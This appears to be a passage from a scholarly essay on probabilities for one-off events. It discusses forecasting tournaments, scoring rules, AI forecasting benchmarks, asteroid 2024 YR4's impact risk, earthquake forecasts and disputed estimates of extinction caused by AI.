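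Turner replies that Cleland gets this result by treating prediction as strict deduction. He suggests comparing likelihoods instead, and in that looser sense an impact predicts iridium and an epidemic doesn't. He also thinks Cleland treats two different claims as one. The first is that nobody can predict the iridium from an impact, in which case there is no prediction to test. The second is that the iridium can be predicted but the layer may since have disappeared, in which case there is a prediction, though not a risky one. Vague predictions can also be novel. Nobody could have designed the impact hypothesis to fit the French ammonites, because Ward hadn't found them yet.

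Suppose geologists could find an iridium layer after only 30% of impacts, and that without an impact the probability of such a layer is 0.1%. Finding the layer would multiply the odds of an impact by 300, while failing to find it would reduce them by only about 30%. So Cleland is right that a failed prediction about the distant past often counts for little, but a successful one can count for a great deal, even if it was unlikely to succeed. She is also right that Ward's fossils would have been equally good evidence if he had found them by chance, as we should expect if the strength of evidence depends on the likelihoods.

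### Novel facts in the history of drift

The predictions that changed geologists' minds in the 1960s were specific. Vine and Matthews's idea fixed the order of the stripes and their relative widths, and Wilson's fixed the direction of slip on each fault. Several philosophers have therefore taken plate tectonics as a model case of novel prediction. According to Iseda, Rachel Laudan and Larry Laudan explained the sudden agreement by arguing that scientists differ in how much they demand of a theory before they accept it. The most demanding want a successful novel prediction, so on this account even they could accept drift once it had made one.

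Richard Nunan examined the same history from a Bayesian point of view in 1984. Frankel had proposed that a fact is novel for a theory if the theory's own supporters haven't already used a similar fact to support it. Nunan objected that this would not impress a rival who had an explanation for the same fact. He counted a fact as novel if nobody had used it to support a rival theory and no such theory could readily explain it. This definition comes close to requiring a high likelihood ratio, and it doesn't depend on when the evidence was collected. Nunan found that some of the evidence Hess had used for sea-floor spreading was already novel by this definition, though researchers had collected it in the 1950s.

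But if that evidence was so good, why did most geologists wait until 1966? Nunan can reply that Frankel has the same difficulty, since those facts and some of Wegener's evidence are also novel by Frankel's definition. I think the better answer is that the kind of evidence had changed too. Oreskes points out that the evidence of the 1920s consisted of similarities between coasts, fossils or layers of rock, which depended a good deal on who was looking. In the 1960s geologists had measurements. The stripes would have been very persuasive even if a ship had recorded them in 1950 and nobody had understood them until later. So we can't conclude from the geologists' reaction that they gave extra credit for prediction as such.

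Burns (2022), in *Predictive Networks and the Plate Tectonics Revolution*, suggests why these successes mattered so much. Burns looks at how scientists' commitments, which may be theories, methods or sets of dates, fit together. Two commitments can agree or clash in what they lead people to expect. When they clash, something has to change, and a network of overlapping agreements helps show what. Sometimes separate lines of research suddenly agree, which Burns calls "snapping together". The people who dated reversals in lava on land weren't trying to explain the ocean floor, yet their dates fitted the stripes. Supporters of fixed continents needed larger and larger changes to keep their network consistent.

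This suggests that both sides in the argument between Cleland and Turner focus too much on single hypotheses. The hypothesis that Africa and South America were once joined does not predict the width of a magnetic stripe. Geologists needed sea-floor spreading, a spreading rate and a list of magnetic reversals to predict that width, and their success supported the whole combination.

### From the mechanism to the opening of the Atlantic

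The successful predictions most directly supported a general mechanism, sea-floor spreading, and through it the opening of the Atlantic. Geologists could test the mechanism at one ridge after another, even though the Atlantic opened only once.

The drilling came closer to testing the history itself, because each hole dated a stage in the growth of the South Atlantic. But the holes covered only about the later half of that growth. For the earlier half, and for the claim that the continents had once touched, geologists still relied on extrapolation and on the fit of the coasts, the fossils and the traces of ancient ice.

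The older evidence from fossils and traces of ice had not changed, but by 1967 it raised the probability of continental drift by more. Suppose a geologist had always thought this evidence 50 times as probable if the continents had been joined as if they hadn't. In 1930, with no believable way for continents to move, he might have put the odds of drift at 1:999 before considering the evidence, which would then have raised the probability only to about 5%. In 1967, if sea-floor spreading alone had brought him to even odds, the same evidence would have raised the probability to 98%.

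## Can probabilities for one-off events be checked against outcomes?

If someone gives a government a 70% probability of falling this year and it survives, the forecast may still have been a good one. One outcome can't verify a figure like 70%, as Reichenbach pointed out, and it can't refute one either. But many forecasts by the same person can be checked together. Suppose someone has made 100 forecasts at 70%, about elections, wars, exchange rates and court cases. If about 70 came true, the forecaster is calibrated at that level. If only 40 did, something is wrong with the forecasts, even though no two of the events were alike.

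### Scoring a forecast

Tournaments usually grade forecasts with a scoring rule, a formula that compares the stated probabilities with what happened. The most common one comes from the meteorologist Glenn Brier. It adds up the squared gaps between the forecaster's probabilities and the truth, as Joyce did with the geologist's credences about the tsunami. A forecaster who gives 70% to the government's falling also gives 30% to its surviving, so the Brier score is

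(0.7 − 1)² + (0.3 − 0)² = 0.18 if it falls, and

(0.7 − 0)² + (0.3 − 1)² = 0.98 if it survives.

Lower scores are better. A perfect forecast scores 0, the worst possible one scores 2, and a 50% forecast on a yes-or-no question scores 0.5 whatever the outcome.

The logarithmic score is −ln q, where q is the probability the forecaster gave to the outcome that happened. For the same forecast, the score is −ln 0.7 = 0.36 if the government falls and −ln 0.3 = 1.20 if it survives.

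Under both rules, forecasters can expect to do best by stating their real credences. Someone whose credence is 70% expects a Brier score of 0.7 × 0.18 + 0.3 × 0.98 = 0.42 if they say 70%. If they say 90%, they should expect 0.7 × 0.02 + 0.3 × 1.62 = 0.50, and if they say 50%, they will get 0.50 whatever happens. In general, stating q when your credence is p adds 2(q − p)² to the Brier score you should expect.

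The rules differ most for confident mistakes. A forecaster who says 99% and is wrong gets a Brier score of 1.96 and a logarithmic score of 4.6. One who says 100% and is wrong gets a Brier score of 2 but an infinite logarithmic score, which no number of later correct forecasts can offset.

### Hundreds of questions about world affairs

In 2011 IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence services, began a four-year forecasting tournament. It funded five university groups to forecast the same events and graded them by Brier score. *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, 2014) describes how the winning group, the Good Judgment Project, worked in the first two years. The group recruited volunteers to answer questions such as whether Silvio Berlusconi would leave office before 2012. They could update their answers as often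 as they liked until a question closed.

The researchers randomly assigned volunteers to work alone or in teams, with or without a short course in reasoning about probability. After the first year they put the most accurate 2%, whom they called superforecasters, into elite teams. These are some of the average Brier scores from the second year, for questions that stayed open for at least a month:

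| Forecasters | First week | Middle two weeks | Last week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alone, no training | 0.46 | 0.39 | 0.26 |
| In a team, with training | 0.40 | 0.28 | 0.16 |
| Superforecasters | 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.07 |

In their first week on a question, the untrained volunteers working alone did only slightly better than someone who always said 50%. The superforecasters did much better, and their scores are evidence that forecasting takes skill. If they had just been lucky in the first year, their scores should have fallen back towards the average in the second, and they didn't. But in the second year they worked with other very good forecasters, which may have hidden some decline, so we can't tell how much of their lead each would have kept alone.

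Moore, Swift and colleagues (2017), in *Confidence Calibration in a Multiyear Geopolitical Forecasting Competition*, checked the calibration of 494,552 forecasts that 2,860 of the project's volunteers made over three years. On average, the volunteers gave 65.4% to the outcome they thought most likely, and that outcome happened 63.3% of the time. They were more overconfident in the 7.8% of forecasts where they gave an outcome 100%, since only 84% of those outcomes happened. An hour of training improved calibration. Overconfidence averaged 4.3 percentage points among untrained volunteers working alone and 0.7 among trained volunteers in teams.

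Half a million forecasts are weaker evidence than their number suggests, because they answered only 344 questions. If an election result surprises a thousand volunteers, their errors are closer to one mistake than to a thousand independent ones. *Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations* (2026) reports that even over all four years, the project's data cover only 498 closed questions.

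Still, the Good Judgment Project won every year. Tetlock, Lu and Mellers report in *False Dichotomy Alert* that the project's average Brier scores were between 25% and 70% lower than those of the comparison groups, including a prediction market of intelligence analysts with access to classified information. Tetlock and Mellers worked on the project, but IARPA made sure the scoring was impartial.

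The psychologist Philip Tetlock, who helped lead the project, uses these results to answer people who say that unique events can't have probabilities. In an interview quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Allegedly Unique Events*, he suggests grouping all the events that clever people call unique and seeing whether anyone can forecast them. Some people reliably can, so he thinks the events may not be so unique. Another possibility is that the events are as unique as they look, but some people are consistently good at weighing evidence about them.

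### People against machines

AI systems now compete in some of these tournaments, including ForecastBench, which takes questions from data series and prediction markets. In October 2025, Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger reported in *How well can large language models predict the future?* that superforecasters were still ahead of the best AI model. By July 2026, several AI systems had scores statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters', according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*.

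The institute had last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024, so it had to extrapolate to make the comparison. Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, objects in its reply, *Not So Fast*, that those superforecasters had worked largely alone and hardly updated their answers. It adds that an earlier model's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the market prices it was given, so the model may have done little more than copy them.

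The forecasting website Metaculus sets people and AI systems the same questions at the same time. It compares a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best bots. A score of 0 means the teams did equally well, and a negative score means the professionals did better. In the second quarter of 2025, the bots scored −20 (95% confidence interval −29 to −11). In spring 2026, Metaculus reported a score of −1.25 on 99 questions (interval −4.87 to 2.37). *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) gives the latest score as −0.26. The professionals were clearly better in 2025, but the 2026 scores don't show which team is better now.

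Luck also matters a great deal in competitions between individuals. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* reports that two people finished ahead of a third-place AI system in the spring 2026 Metaculus Cup. Partway through the summer competition, only two people and two AI systems from the spring top ten were in the top ten again. About a hundred questions are enough to detect large differences in skill but not small ones.

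### What 17% can tell an oil trader

Scott Alexander uses records like these to defend one-off probabilities in Astral Codex Ten. He imagines that Samotsvety, a team of very successful forecasters, gives President Biden a 17% chance of being impeached. Changing the team's figures, say by rounding 17% to 20% or turning it into 83%, would make them less well calibrated. An oil trader who relied on Samotsvety's figures would make better decisions over time than one who picked numbers at random. Alexander concludes that 17% has something special about it that an arbitrary number such as 38% lacks, and that we may as well call it the chance of impeachment, though he would accept another word.

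He also says that even the last digit of a superforecaster's figure carries information. The tournament data support him on precision. In *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment*, Friedman, Baker and colleagues (2018) rounded 888,328 forecasts to the few levels that phrases such as "likely" and "very unlikely" can express. This consistently made the forecasts less accurate.

These numbers clearly carry information, but 17% isn't necessarily the one correct figure for this event. Suppose Samotsvety give 17% to 100 events, and 17 of them happen. A better-informed team might give 7% to 50 of the same events and 27% to the other 50, and also be calibrated, even though the two teams would disagree about every event. The better-informed team would get a lower Brier score, but a third team might do better still. A good record is a reason to trust a forecaster's number over a worse forecaster's,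 which is all the oil trader needs.

Testing credences in this way combines Bayesian and frequentist statistics, which people often treat as rivals. In *Bayesian inferences and frequentist evaluations* (2026), the statistician Andrew Gelman takes up Donald Rubin's old point that Bayesian statistics is a way of reaching conclusions from data and assumptions, while frequentist statistics is a way of evaluating conclusions, however someone reached them. You can therefore calculate a probability with Bayes' rule and then check how often the events you give that probability happen. If your prior and likelihoods are right, you will be calibrated in the long run. Checking is worthwhile because nobody can be sure that they are right.

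One of Gelman's readers asked how a frequentist would find the probability that everyone on the next crewed flight around the Moon will return alive. Another suggested fitting a statistical model to a table of comparable past events and checking the model's calibration. A third denied that this was frequentist, because nobody could repeat the sampling. The objection is fair, since somebody has to judge which launches are comparable, but the check can still expose a bad model. A strict frequentist can accept the check and still deny that the flight itself has a probability, because the frequency describes the set of forecasts.

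### Calibrated and ignorant

A calibrated forecaster can still be useless. Moore and colleagues give the example of a city where it rains on half of all days and a weather forecaster who says 50% every day. The forecaster is perfectly calibrated, but the forecasts don't help anyone decide whether to take an umbrella. Scoring rules penalize such forecasts. This forecaster's Brier score is always 0.50, while a calibrated colleague who says 90% on half the days and 10% on the rest averages a better 0.18. The tournament volunteers were more like the colleague, because their probabilities varied widely and the events they rated more likely happened more often.

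A forecaster who always says 50% has to know how often it rains to be calibrated. In 1998 Dean Foster and Rakesh Vohra proved that a forecaster can become calibrated on any sequence of wet and dry days without knowing this.

Suppose an opponent controls the weather and wants the forecasts to be wrong. If the opponent can predict each forecast, they can make every one badly wrong by sending rain when the forecast chance of rain is below 50% and keeping the day dry otherwise. Foster and Vohra's forecaster therefore chooses partly at random. The opponent may know the method, but must decide the weather before learning which number the forecaster has drawn.

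Foster later published a simpler proof. Roughly, the forecaster uses only ten figures, 5%, 15%, 25% and so on up to 95%, and records how often it has rained after each. If one of them has been right so far to within 5 percentage points, the forecaster uses it again. If none has, then 5% must have been too low, because rain can't fall on fewer than 0% of days, and 95% must have been too high. So there must be two neighbours in the list, say 35% and 45%, where the lower has been too low and the higher too high. In this example, it has rained on more than 40% of the days with a 35% forecast and on fewer than 40% of the days with a 45% forecast.

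The forecaster now picks one of these two at random. If it rains, the record for 35% gets worse, but the record for 45% would have improved. If it stays dry, the reverse is true. The forecaster can set the odds of the draw, based on the sizes of the two errors, so that the expected damage and the expected improvement cancel out whatever the opponent does. The errors then grow much more slowly than the number of days. In the long run, every figure that the forecaster keeps using matches the observed frequency of rain to within about 5 percentage points, and a longer list of figures gives a closer match.

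Calibration alone therefore doesn't prove that someone knows anything about the weather or politics. Alvaro Sandroni later extended the result to a very wide range of tests that examine one forecaster in isolation. Cheating is much harder when forecasters are compared. If a rival who can tell wet days from dry ones forecasts the same days, the randomising forecaster will almost certainly end up with a worse Brier score. This is a good reason to take the Good Judgment Project's victories more seriously than its calibration.

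### Good at elections, untested on aliens

Anyone who checks a record has to decide which forecasts to count together, so the reference class problem returns. Suppose a person's 70% forecasts come true 80% of the time for elections and 60% of the time for wars. If they make equal numbers of each, their 70% forecasts are perfectly calibrated overall, but the ones about wars are too high.

A forecast is even harder to judge when the forecaster has no record on the subject. Narayanan and Kapoor's *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* gives the example of someone who has predicted elections very accurately and then announces, without giving any evidence, that aliens will land within a year. We wouldn't become more worried about aliens, because we have no reason to think that skill at predicting elections carries over to predicting alien landings.

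Some evidence suggests that forecasting skill may not carry over to less exotic subjects either. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) describes Jacob Steinhardt's study of forecasts about AI models' scores on tests such as mathematics problems. Both superforecasters and machine learning researchers expected much slower progress than occurred. By the second year the researchers were better calibrated, but the superforecasters' estimates were still too low. In another tournament, begun in 2022, superforecasters and subject experts answered questions about long-term dangers such as pandemics and nuclear war. On the 38 questions with answers by mid-2025, the two groups did equally well overall, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*.

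When Alexander asked two AI forecasting systems how likely the United States and China were to agree a treaty to slow down AI, they gave 1% and 2.2%. His own movement is putting money and effort into getting such a treaty. He decided that the question was probably too unlike those the systems had forecast well, but admits in Astral Codex Ten that it was "a bad look" to reject them the first time their forecasts conflicted with his views. He may be right, but people could use the same excuse to dismiss any forecast they dislike, so it is better to decide which subjects a record covers before seeing the forecast.

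### The forecaster who never goes below 1%

Very small probabilities are especially hard to check. IARPA chose questions about outcomes that experts thought had a probability between 10% and 90%, so its tournament provides little evidence about whether anyone can distinguish 1% from 0.01%. Tetlock and colleagues accept that methods for improving forecasts will probably help less as events become rarer.

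Narayanan and Kapoor use a thought experiment to argue that nobody could detect such mistakes in practice. Forecaster F knows the true probability of every event and always states it. Forecaster G also knows it but never states a probability below 1%, so G's forecasts are too high for the rarest events. The true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1. They conclude that it would take about a hundred million forecasts with the logarithmic score, or a trillion with the Brier score, to have a 95% chance that F's average score is better than G's.

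To see where such figures come from, write ε for G's minimum of 0.01. The two forecasters differ only when the true probability p is below ε. In those cases G's forecast of ε adds 2(ε − p)² to the expected Brier score. Averaged over all events, F's advantage is

∫₀^ε 2(ε − p)² dp = 2ε³/3, or about 0.00000067 per forecast.

With the logarithmic score, a similar calculation gives about ε²/4, or 0.000025. These tiny advantages have to show through the luck in the scores. If the luck in the difference between the two scores has variance V per forecast, we need roughly

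2.7 × V / (advantage)²

forecasts from each person, where 2.7 comes from the requirement of a 95% chance.

Narayanan and Kapoor assume that F and G forecast different events, so V includes all the ordinary luck in both people's forecasts. V is then 0.5 for the logarithmic score and 0.31 for the Brier score, and the formula gives about 2 billion and 2 trillion respectively. Their own figures are about a twentieth of that for the logarithmic score and about half for the Brier score, because they kept only the powers of ε (1/ε⁴ and 1/ε⁶) and left out the constants.

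But a tournament can ask both people the same questions. On 99% of them F and G give identical answers and get identical scores, so luck on those questions makes no difference to the comparison. V falls enormously:

| | Logarithmic score | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| F's average advantage per forecast | 0.000025 | 0.00000067 |
| V with different questions | 0.5 | 0.31 |
| Forecasts needed | 2 billion | 2 trillion |
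| V with the same questions | 0.000025 | 0.000000013 |
| Forecasts needed | 110,000 | 80,000 |

These figures are rough because they depend on the few rare events that happen. With either rule, though, they are on the order of a hundred thousand, not a hundred million or a trillion.

We can reduce the number further by leaving out the questions on which F and G agree. Only about 1% of the 110,000 questions concern events with a true probability below 1%, so a tournament made up entirely of such events would need roughly 1,000 questions. Larger errors take fewer questions to detect. Suppose someone gives a probability of 1% to each of 300 unrelated events whose true probability is one in a million. Almost certainly none of them will happen, whereas if 1% were right, there would be only a 5% chance of that.

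We can therefore catch a forecaster who exaggerates small risks if we can ask about hundreds of separate rare events and learn the outcomes reasonably soon. That might work for bankruptcies or aircraft failures, but Narayanan and Kapoor are concerned with human extinction, for which no such set of events exists. Their conclusion about existing records still holds after their arithmetic is corrected, because tournaments so far have asked only a few hundred questions, nearly all of them about much more probable events.

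### Cournot's principle

We can't observe a probability of 70%, only whether the event happens, so we need a rule for deciding when outcomes count against a probability. The French mathematician Antoine Augustin Cournot proposed one in 1843. On his view, we test probabilities against the world through events whose probability is extremely small. If someone names such an event in advance, we can be practically certain that it won't happen, and if it does, we should reject the probabilities that made it so improbable. Kolmogorov included a version of this principle in his 1933 book.

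Naming the event in advance matters. Any given series of heads and tails in 100 tosses of a fair coin has a probability of less than 1 in 10³⁰, yet one of these series always occurs. But if someone writes down a series beforehand and the coin then produces exactly that series, we should stop believing that the coin was fair and the person was guessing.

Under Cournot's principle, we can test 100 forecasts of 70% even though we can't test one. If the probabilities are right, the chance that 50 or fewer of the events happen is about 1 in 45,000. We can name that result beforehand and agree to reject the forecasts if it occurs. The events needn't resemble each other. They can even be connected, as long as the forecaster knows each outcome before making the next forecast, because each forecast should then take the earlier outcomes into account. In IARPA's tournament many questions were open at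 the same time, so one unexpected crisis could make a whole group of forecasts fail together, and a bad result would have been weaker evidence against the forecasts.

A single event can refute a forecast only if the forecaster gave it a tiny probability. If an asteroid hits the Earth after someone put the risk at one in a billion, the calculation was almost certainly flawed. If they had said 30%, we would learn very little from the impact about whether 30% was right. There is no sharp cutoff for how small the probability must be, so people have to choose one, preferably before they see the outcome.

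Frequentists need Cournot's principle as well, since any finite run of results is compatible with any limiting frequency. If a coin lands heads 900 times in 1,000 tosses, we conclude that it is biased only because a fair coin would be very unlikely to give that result.

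## When is the evidence too weak to fix a probability?

A forecaster who has done well on elections may have no record on asteroids or extinction. The probability then has to rest on evidence about the event itself. This evidence is sometimes so strong that people with very different priors come to agree, but it can also be so weak that their estimates barely change.

### Asteroid 2024 YR4

On 27 December 2024 a telescope in Chile detected an asteroid that had passed the Earth two days earlier. *Lessons Learned from Near-Earth Asteroid 2024 YR4* (Borzych, 2025) describes how the estimated risk of an impact then changed. Three centres that calculate such risks, one at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory and two in Italy, soon found a probability of about 0.05% that the asteroid would hit the Earth on 22 December 2032. The figure passed 1% on 27 January and reached 3.1% on 18 February, the highest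 NASA had ever recorded for an object of that size or larger (*Latest Calculations Conclude Asteroid 2024 YR4 Now Poses No Significant Threat*, 2025). The probability halved the next day. A week after the peak, the European Space Agency put it at 0.001% (*Asteroid 2024 YR4 no longer poses significant impact risk*, 2025).

These figures come from measurements of the asteroid's position against the stars, not from a count of past impacts. Each measurement has a small error, so many slightly different orbits fit the data. The centres project these orbits forward to December 2032, give more weight to those that fit better, and calculate the share of the total weight that belongs to orbits that hit the Earth. Asteroids of this size hit the Earth about once in 5,000 years (Farnocchia, 2025, *Potential impactor 2024 YR4*), so a count would give about 0.02% for any one year.

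By 2032 the small differences between the orbits will have grown into large ones, mostly in when the asteroid arrives. The possible positions therefore lie along a thin band, and we can treat them roughly as points on a line. If the best estimate is a distance m from the centre of a target of width w, and the standard deviation σ measures the uncertainty, the probability of a hit is roughly

w / (σ√(2π)) × e^(−m²/2σ²), as long as w is small compared with σ.

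Suppose new measurements reduce the uncertainty, but the best estimate still puts the asteroid 280,000 km from the Earth's centre. The Earth's gravity pulls passing objects in, so the target is about 17,000 km wide, which is more than the Earth's diameter.

| Uncertainty σ (km) | Probability of impact |
|---|---|
| 1,000,000 | 0.65% |
| 500,000 | 1.2% |
| 280,000 | 1.5% |
| 140,000 | 0.66% |
| 70,000 | 0.003% |

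The probability rises until σ equals m and then falls sharply, even though this asteroid was always going to miss. ESA (2025) explained on the day 2024 YR4's probability peaked that the Earth fills a larger part of the uncertainty region as the region shrinks, until the region no longer includes the Earth. The best estimate for 2024 YR4 also moved, which is partly why its probability went higher than in the table.

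ESA called the rise in 2024 YR4's impact probability "an expected result", but there is a limit to how large a rise anyone can consistently expect. A probability today has to equal the average of its possible values tomorrow, weighted by their likelihood. If an asteroid has a 0.5% probability of hitting, the chance that its figure will ever reach 1% can't be more than 50%, because 1 in 100 of the asteroids that reach 1% should hit. In mid-January, according to Borzych, JPL's simulations gave a 70% chance that the figure for 2024 YR4 would pass 1%. This implies an impact probability of at least 0.7%, but JPL's own figure was still about 0.5% on 21 January. The two Italian centres had 0.99% and 0.89%.

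The centres used much the same observations but trusted them to different degrees. They met to compare their choices, and at the peak their estimates were 3.1%, 2.8% and 2.3%. Despite these differences, nobody looking carefully at the evidence could have defended 30% or 0.03%.

### How seven observations settled a question

Calculations like these also need a prior over possible orbits. The prior matters most just after a discovery, when astronomers know where an asteroid is in the sky but hardly know how far away it is. Farnocchia, Chesley and Micheli (2015), in *Systematic ranging and late warning asteroid impacts*, tested three priors on 2008 TC₃, a small asteroid that hit Sudan about 20 hours after its discovery. The Jeffreys prior comes from a general mathematical rule and here favours nearby orbits. The uniform prior treats all distances and speeds towards or away from us as equally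 probable. The population prior uses a model of the asteroids in the solar system.

| Evidence | Jeffreys | Uniform | Population |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 observations over 43 minutes | 63% | 4.4% | 2.4% |
| 7 observations over 99 minutes | 100% | 100% | 100% |

After four observations, the probability of impact depended mainly on the prior. After three more, it hardly depended on the prior, because orbits without an impact no longer fitted the data.

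The researchers also had some grounds for choosing between the priors. The Jeffreys prior gave an asteroid that was in fact far away in the main belt a 17% probability of hitting the Earth, compared with less than 0.01% under either of the others, so they stopped using it for this purpose. Bad measurements can still produce a misleading probability whichever prior is used. In 2004, large errors in the first observations of another asteroid, 2004 AS₁, led to an impact probability of around 10% under all three priors, though the asteroid was much too far away to hit.

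### The Moon, and a smaller asteroid

By the spring of 2025 astronomers had ruled out an impact on the Earth in 2032 but not one on the Moon. The asteroid then became too faint for telescopes on the ground. *JWST Observations of Asteroid 2024 YR4 Rule Out a 2032 Lunar Impact* (De Wit, Rivkin and colleagues, 2026) gives the numbers needed to calculate the remaining risk. The best estimate put the asteroid 269,000 km along the line from the Earth, with a standard deviation of 23,000 km. To hit the Moon, it had to be between 257,870 and 260,500 km along, a target 2,630 km wide whose middle was about 9,800 km from the best estimate. The formula gives 4.2%, and the published probability was 4%.

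In February 2026 the James Webb Space Telescope found the asteroid again. The new estimate was 280,610 km, with a standard deviation of only 720 km. The nearest edge of the strip was now 28 standard deviations away, which rules out a lunar impact. The asteroid also cannot hit the Earth for at least the next 100 years. *Thermophysical characterization of the potentially hazardous near-Earth object 2024 YR4* (Farnocchia, 2026) puts its diameter at about 61 metres.

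Webb's observations also tested the method, because astronomers had predicted where the asteroid would appear and how far off that prediction might be. The asteroid appeared half a standard deviation from the predicted position.

De Wit and colleagues imagine a smaller asteroid, about 10 metres across, on the same orbit. Ground-based telescopes would have lost it in early February 2025, while its probability of impact was above 1%. Without a space telescope, the probability would have stayed at that level because nobody could have collected the data to change it.

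### An earthquake in the San Francisco Bay Area

In 1999 the US Geological Survey gave a probability of 0.7 ± 0.1 that an earthquake of magnitude 6.7 or more would strike the San Francisco Bay Area before 2030. The statisticians David Freedman and Philip Stark tried to work out what this probability meant. They thought the study was unusually careful, but it mixed fault maps, measurements of ground movement, dates of past earthquakes, rules of thumb, expert opinion and computer simulations.

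To interpret a 70% chance of a large earthquake between 2000 and 2030, a frequentist would have to imagine those years repeating many times, with a large earthquake in 70% of the repetitions. But it isn't clear what would stay the same each time. If every detail of the rocks stayed the same, the result might never change, and if some details could vary, someone would have to decide which ones and by how much.

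The Bayesian reading treats 0.7 as a credence, but it is unclear whose, because no single person's beliefs went into all the steps. The ± 0.1 is also hard to interpret, since a person who is 70% confident doesn't normally have an error bar around that confidence.

Freedman and Stark concluded that the 0.7 probability in the Bay Area earthquake forecast was a property of a mathematical model, and that we should care about it only if the model has been shown to match the world. Models of coin tossing have been shown to do so many times. Nobody could test the earthquake model within a human lifetime, because large earthquakes are too rare. Freedman and Stark advised people in the Bay Area to bolt down their houses, store water and largely ignore the forecast.

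Seismologists have a good case for forecasting earthquakes. Satellite receivers can measure the Pacific plate's movement past the North American plate, which is several centimetres a year. Where the faults between the plates are stuck, the rock bends and stores strain, and earthquakes will eventually release much of it. Geologists also dig trenches across faults to date the earthquakes of earlier centuries. On the Hayward fault, which runs through Oakland, they have found about a dozen large earthquakes in the past 1,900 years, most recently in 1868.

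We can get a rough figure without the Survey's models. The Bay Area had about four earthquakes of this size in the nineteenth and twentieth centuries, in 1838, 1868, 1906 and 1989. If they come at random at a rate of one every 50 years, the probability of at least one in 30 years is

1 − e^(−30/50) = 45%.

To get 70% the same way, we would need one such earthquake every 25 years, and the range from 60% to 80% corresponds to one every 33 to 19 years. So the Survey's figure depends heavily on its models of how strain builds up and is released, and Freedman and Stark criticize those models.

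Seismologists can test parts of these models sooner on faults that slip more often. Earthquakes of about magnitude 6 struck Parkfield, a small town on the San Andreas fault, in 1857, 1881, 1901, 1922, 1934 and 1966. In the 1980s the Survey forecast with 95% confidence that the next would come before 1993, but it came in 2004. By Cournot's principle this counts against the forecast, though a 5% event isn't rare enough to count decisively. The 2004 earthquake was about as strong as expected and on the expected stretch of fault, but the researchers were overconfident about its timing, which is mostly what the Bay Area forecast is about.

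The geological evidence is easily strong enough to rule out an earthquake probability of 1% for the Bay Area, but it is much less clear whether it can distinguish 50% from 75%. That difference doesn't matter to someone deciding whether to bolt a bookcase to the wall, or for most building codes. It does matter to an insurer, who has to set a price despite the uncertainty.

### Human extinction caused by AI

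There is now a very public dispute about how likely AI is to wipe out humanity, which would be a one-off event. Cosmos Institute's *Not Even Wrong* lists some of the estimates. The AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky is close to certain that AI will do so, the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton says roughly 10 to 20%, and the investor Marc Andreessen says 0%.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that there are only three ways to convince a sceptic of a probability: counting similar cases, deriving the number from a theory, or asking people to trust your judgement. They think all three fail for AI existential risk.

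To estimate the probability that AI will cause human extinction, people have tried reference classes such as the extinction of animal species, the industrial revolution and accidents that killed many people. None of these provides much evidence about whether anyone will build a superintelligent AI or lose control of it, and there is no accepted theory to use instead. Human extinction from an asteroid impact has never happened either, but scientists have seen thousands of small impacts and can extrapolate to large ones. They can also use data from nuclear tests to estimate how much dust it would take to darken the sky and ruin harvests. For AI, the main unknowns are technical progress and how governments and companies will react, and nobody has a tested model of either.

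That leaves judgement. In the tournament on long-term dangers that began in 2022, AI experts and superforecasters spent months trying to persuade each other. They gave these probabilities that AI would cause human extinction by 2100:

| | A quarter were at or below | Median | A quarter were at or above |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI experts | 0.25% | 3% | 12% |
| Superforecasters | close to 0% | 0.38% | 1% |

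Few people changed their minds. In a follow-up study, many of the disagreements came from general views of the world that had little to do with AI. Narayanan and Kapoor read the forecasters' explanations and found speculation and no quantitative models. They also suspect the figures are too high, partly because people who think AI will transform the world are more likely to work on it.

A wide spread between forecasts could mean that one group is reasoning badly rather than that the evidence is weak. But superforecasters and subject experts have equally good records in this tournament so far, so we have little reason to prefer either group's figures.

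People who make such forecasts reply that everyone makes them, including the critics. A policymaker who calls the risk "negligible" is also making a forecast, but one too vague to check. Numbers also let people track how opinion changes. On the forecasting site Metaculus, the crowd's probability that Russia would invade Ukraine was 34% in mid-December 2021, 45% in late January and 70% by 11 February, while newspapers were still publishing confident articles on both sides. Russia invaded on 24 February. People who disagree about AI can likewise use numbers to say which events would change their minds and by how much.

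Stating probabilities as numbers can also make mistakes easier to notice. Suppose someone puts the probability of extinction at one in a million. They also see a 1% chance that an AI-assisted cyberattack will shut down the US power grid for a day, and they would put extinction at one in a thousand after such an attack. These figures can't all be right, because the chance of the attack followed by extinction is 1% of one in a thousand, or one in 100,000, ten times their original figure for extinction. Someone who had used only the words "negligible", "unlikely" and "worrying" might not have noticed the inconsistency.

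These are good reasons for individuals to write down their credences, but they don't answer Narayanan and Kapoor's main complaint that a government shouldn't restrict people's freedom based on a number nobody can justify to those who disagree. Unlike extinction forecasters, the Ukraine forecasters could follow the Russian army's movements and find out within months who had been right.

### When rival theories predict the same present

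According to a newer objection, from February 2026, Bayesians can give probabilities to unprecedented events, but not all of these probabilities are canonical. A probability is canonical if all reasonable scientific approaches lead to nearly the same value from the available evidence. The risk from an asteroid is canonical even if nothing like it has ever hit, because everyone agrees on how gravity works and each new observation narrows down the orbit. The probability that AI will cause extinction is not canonical, the argument goes, because people disagree about what mechanisms are at work.

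Suppose two theories of AI both predict what we have seen so far. On one the probability of extinction is 90%, and on the other it is 2%. Anna gives the pessimistic theory a probability of 80% and Ben gives it 20%. Anna's overall probability of extinction is then

0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 2% = 72%,

and Ben's is 20%. If both theories make the next year's events equally probable, the likelihood ratio is 1, and a year later Anna and Ben will still be at 72% and 20%. If the evidence instead favoured the optimistic theory by 1,000 to 1, Anna would be at 2.4% and Ben at 2.0%. More data doesn't help unless it is more probable on one theory than on the other.

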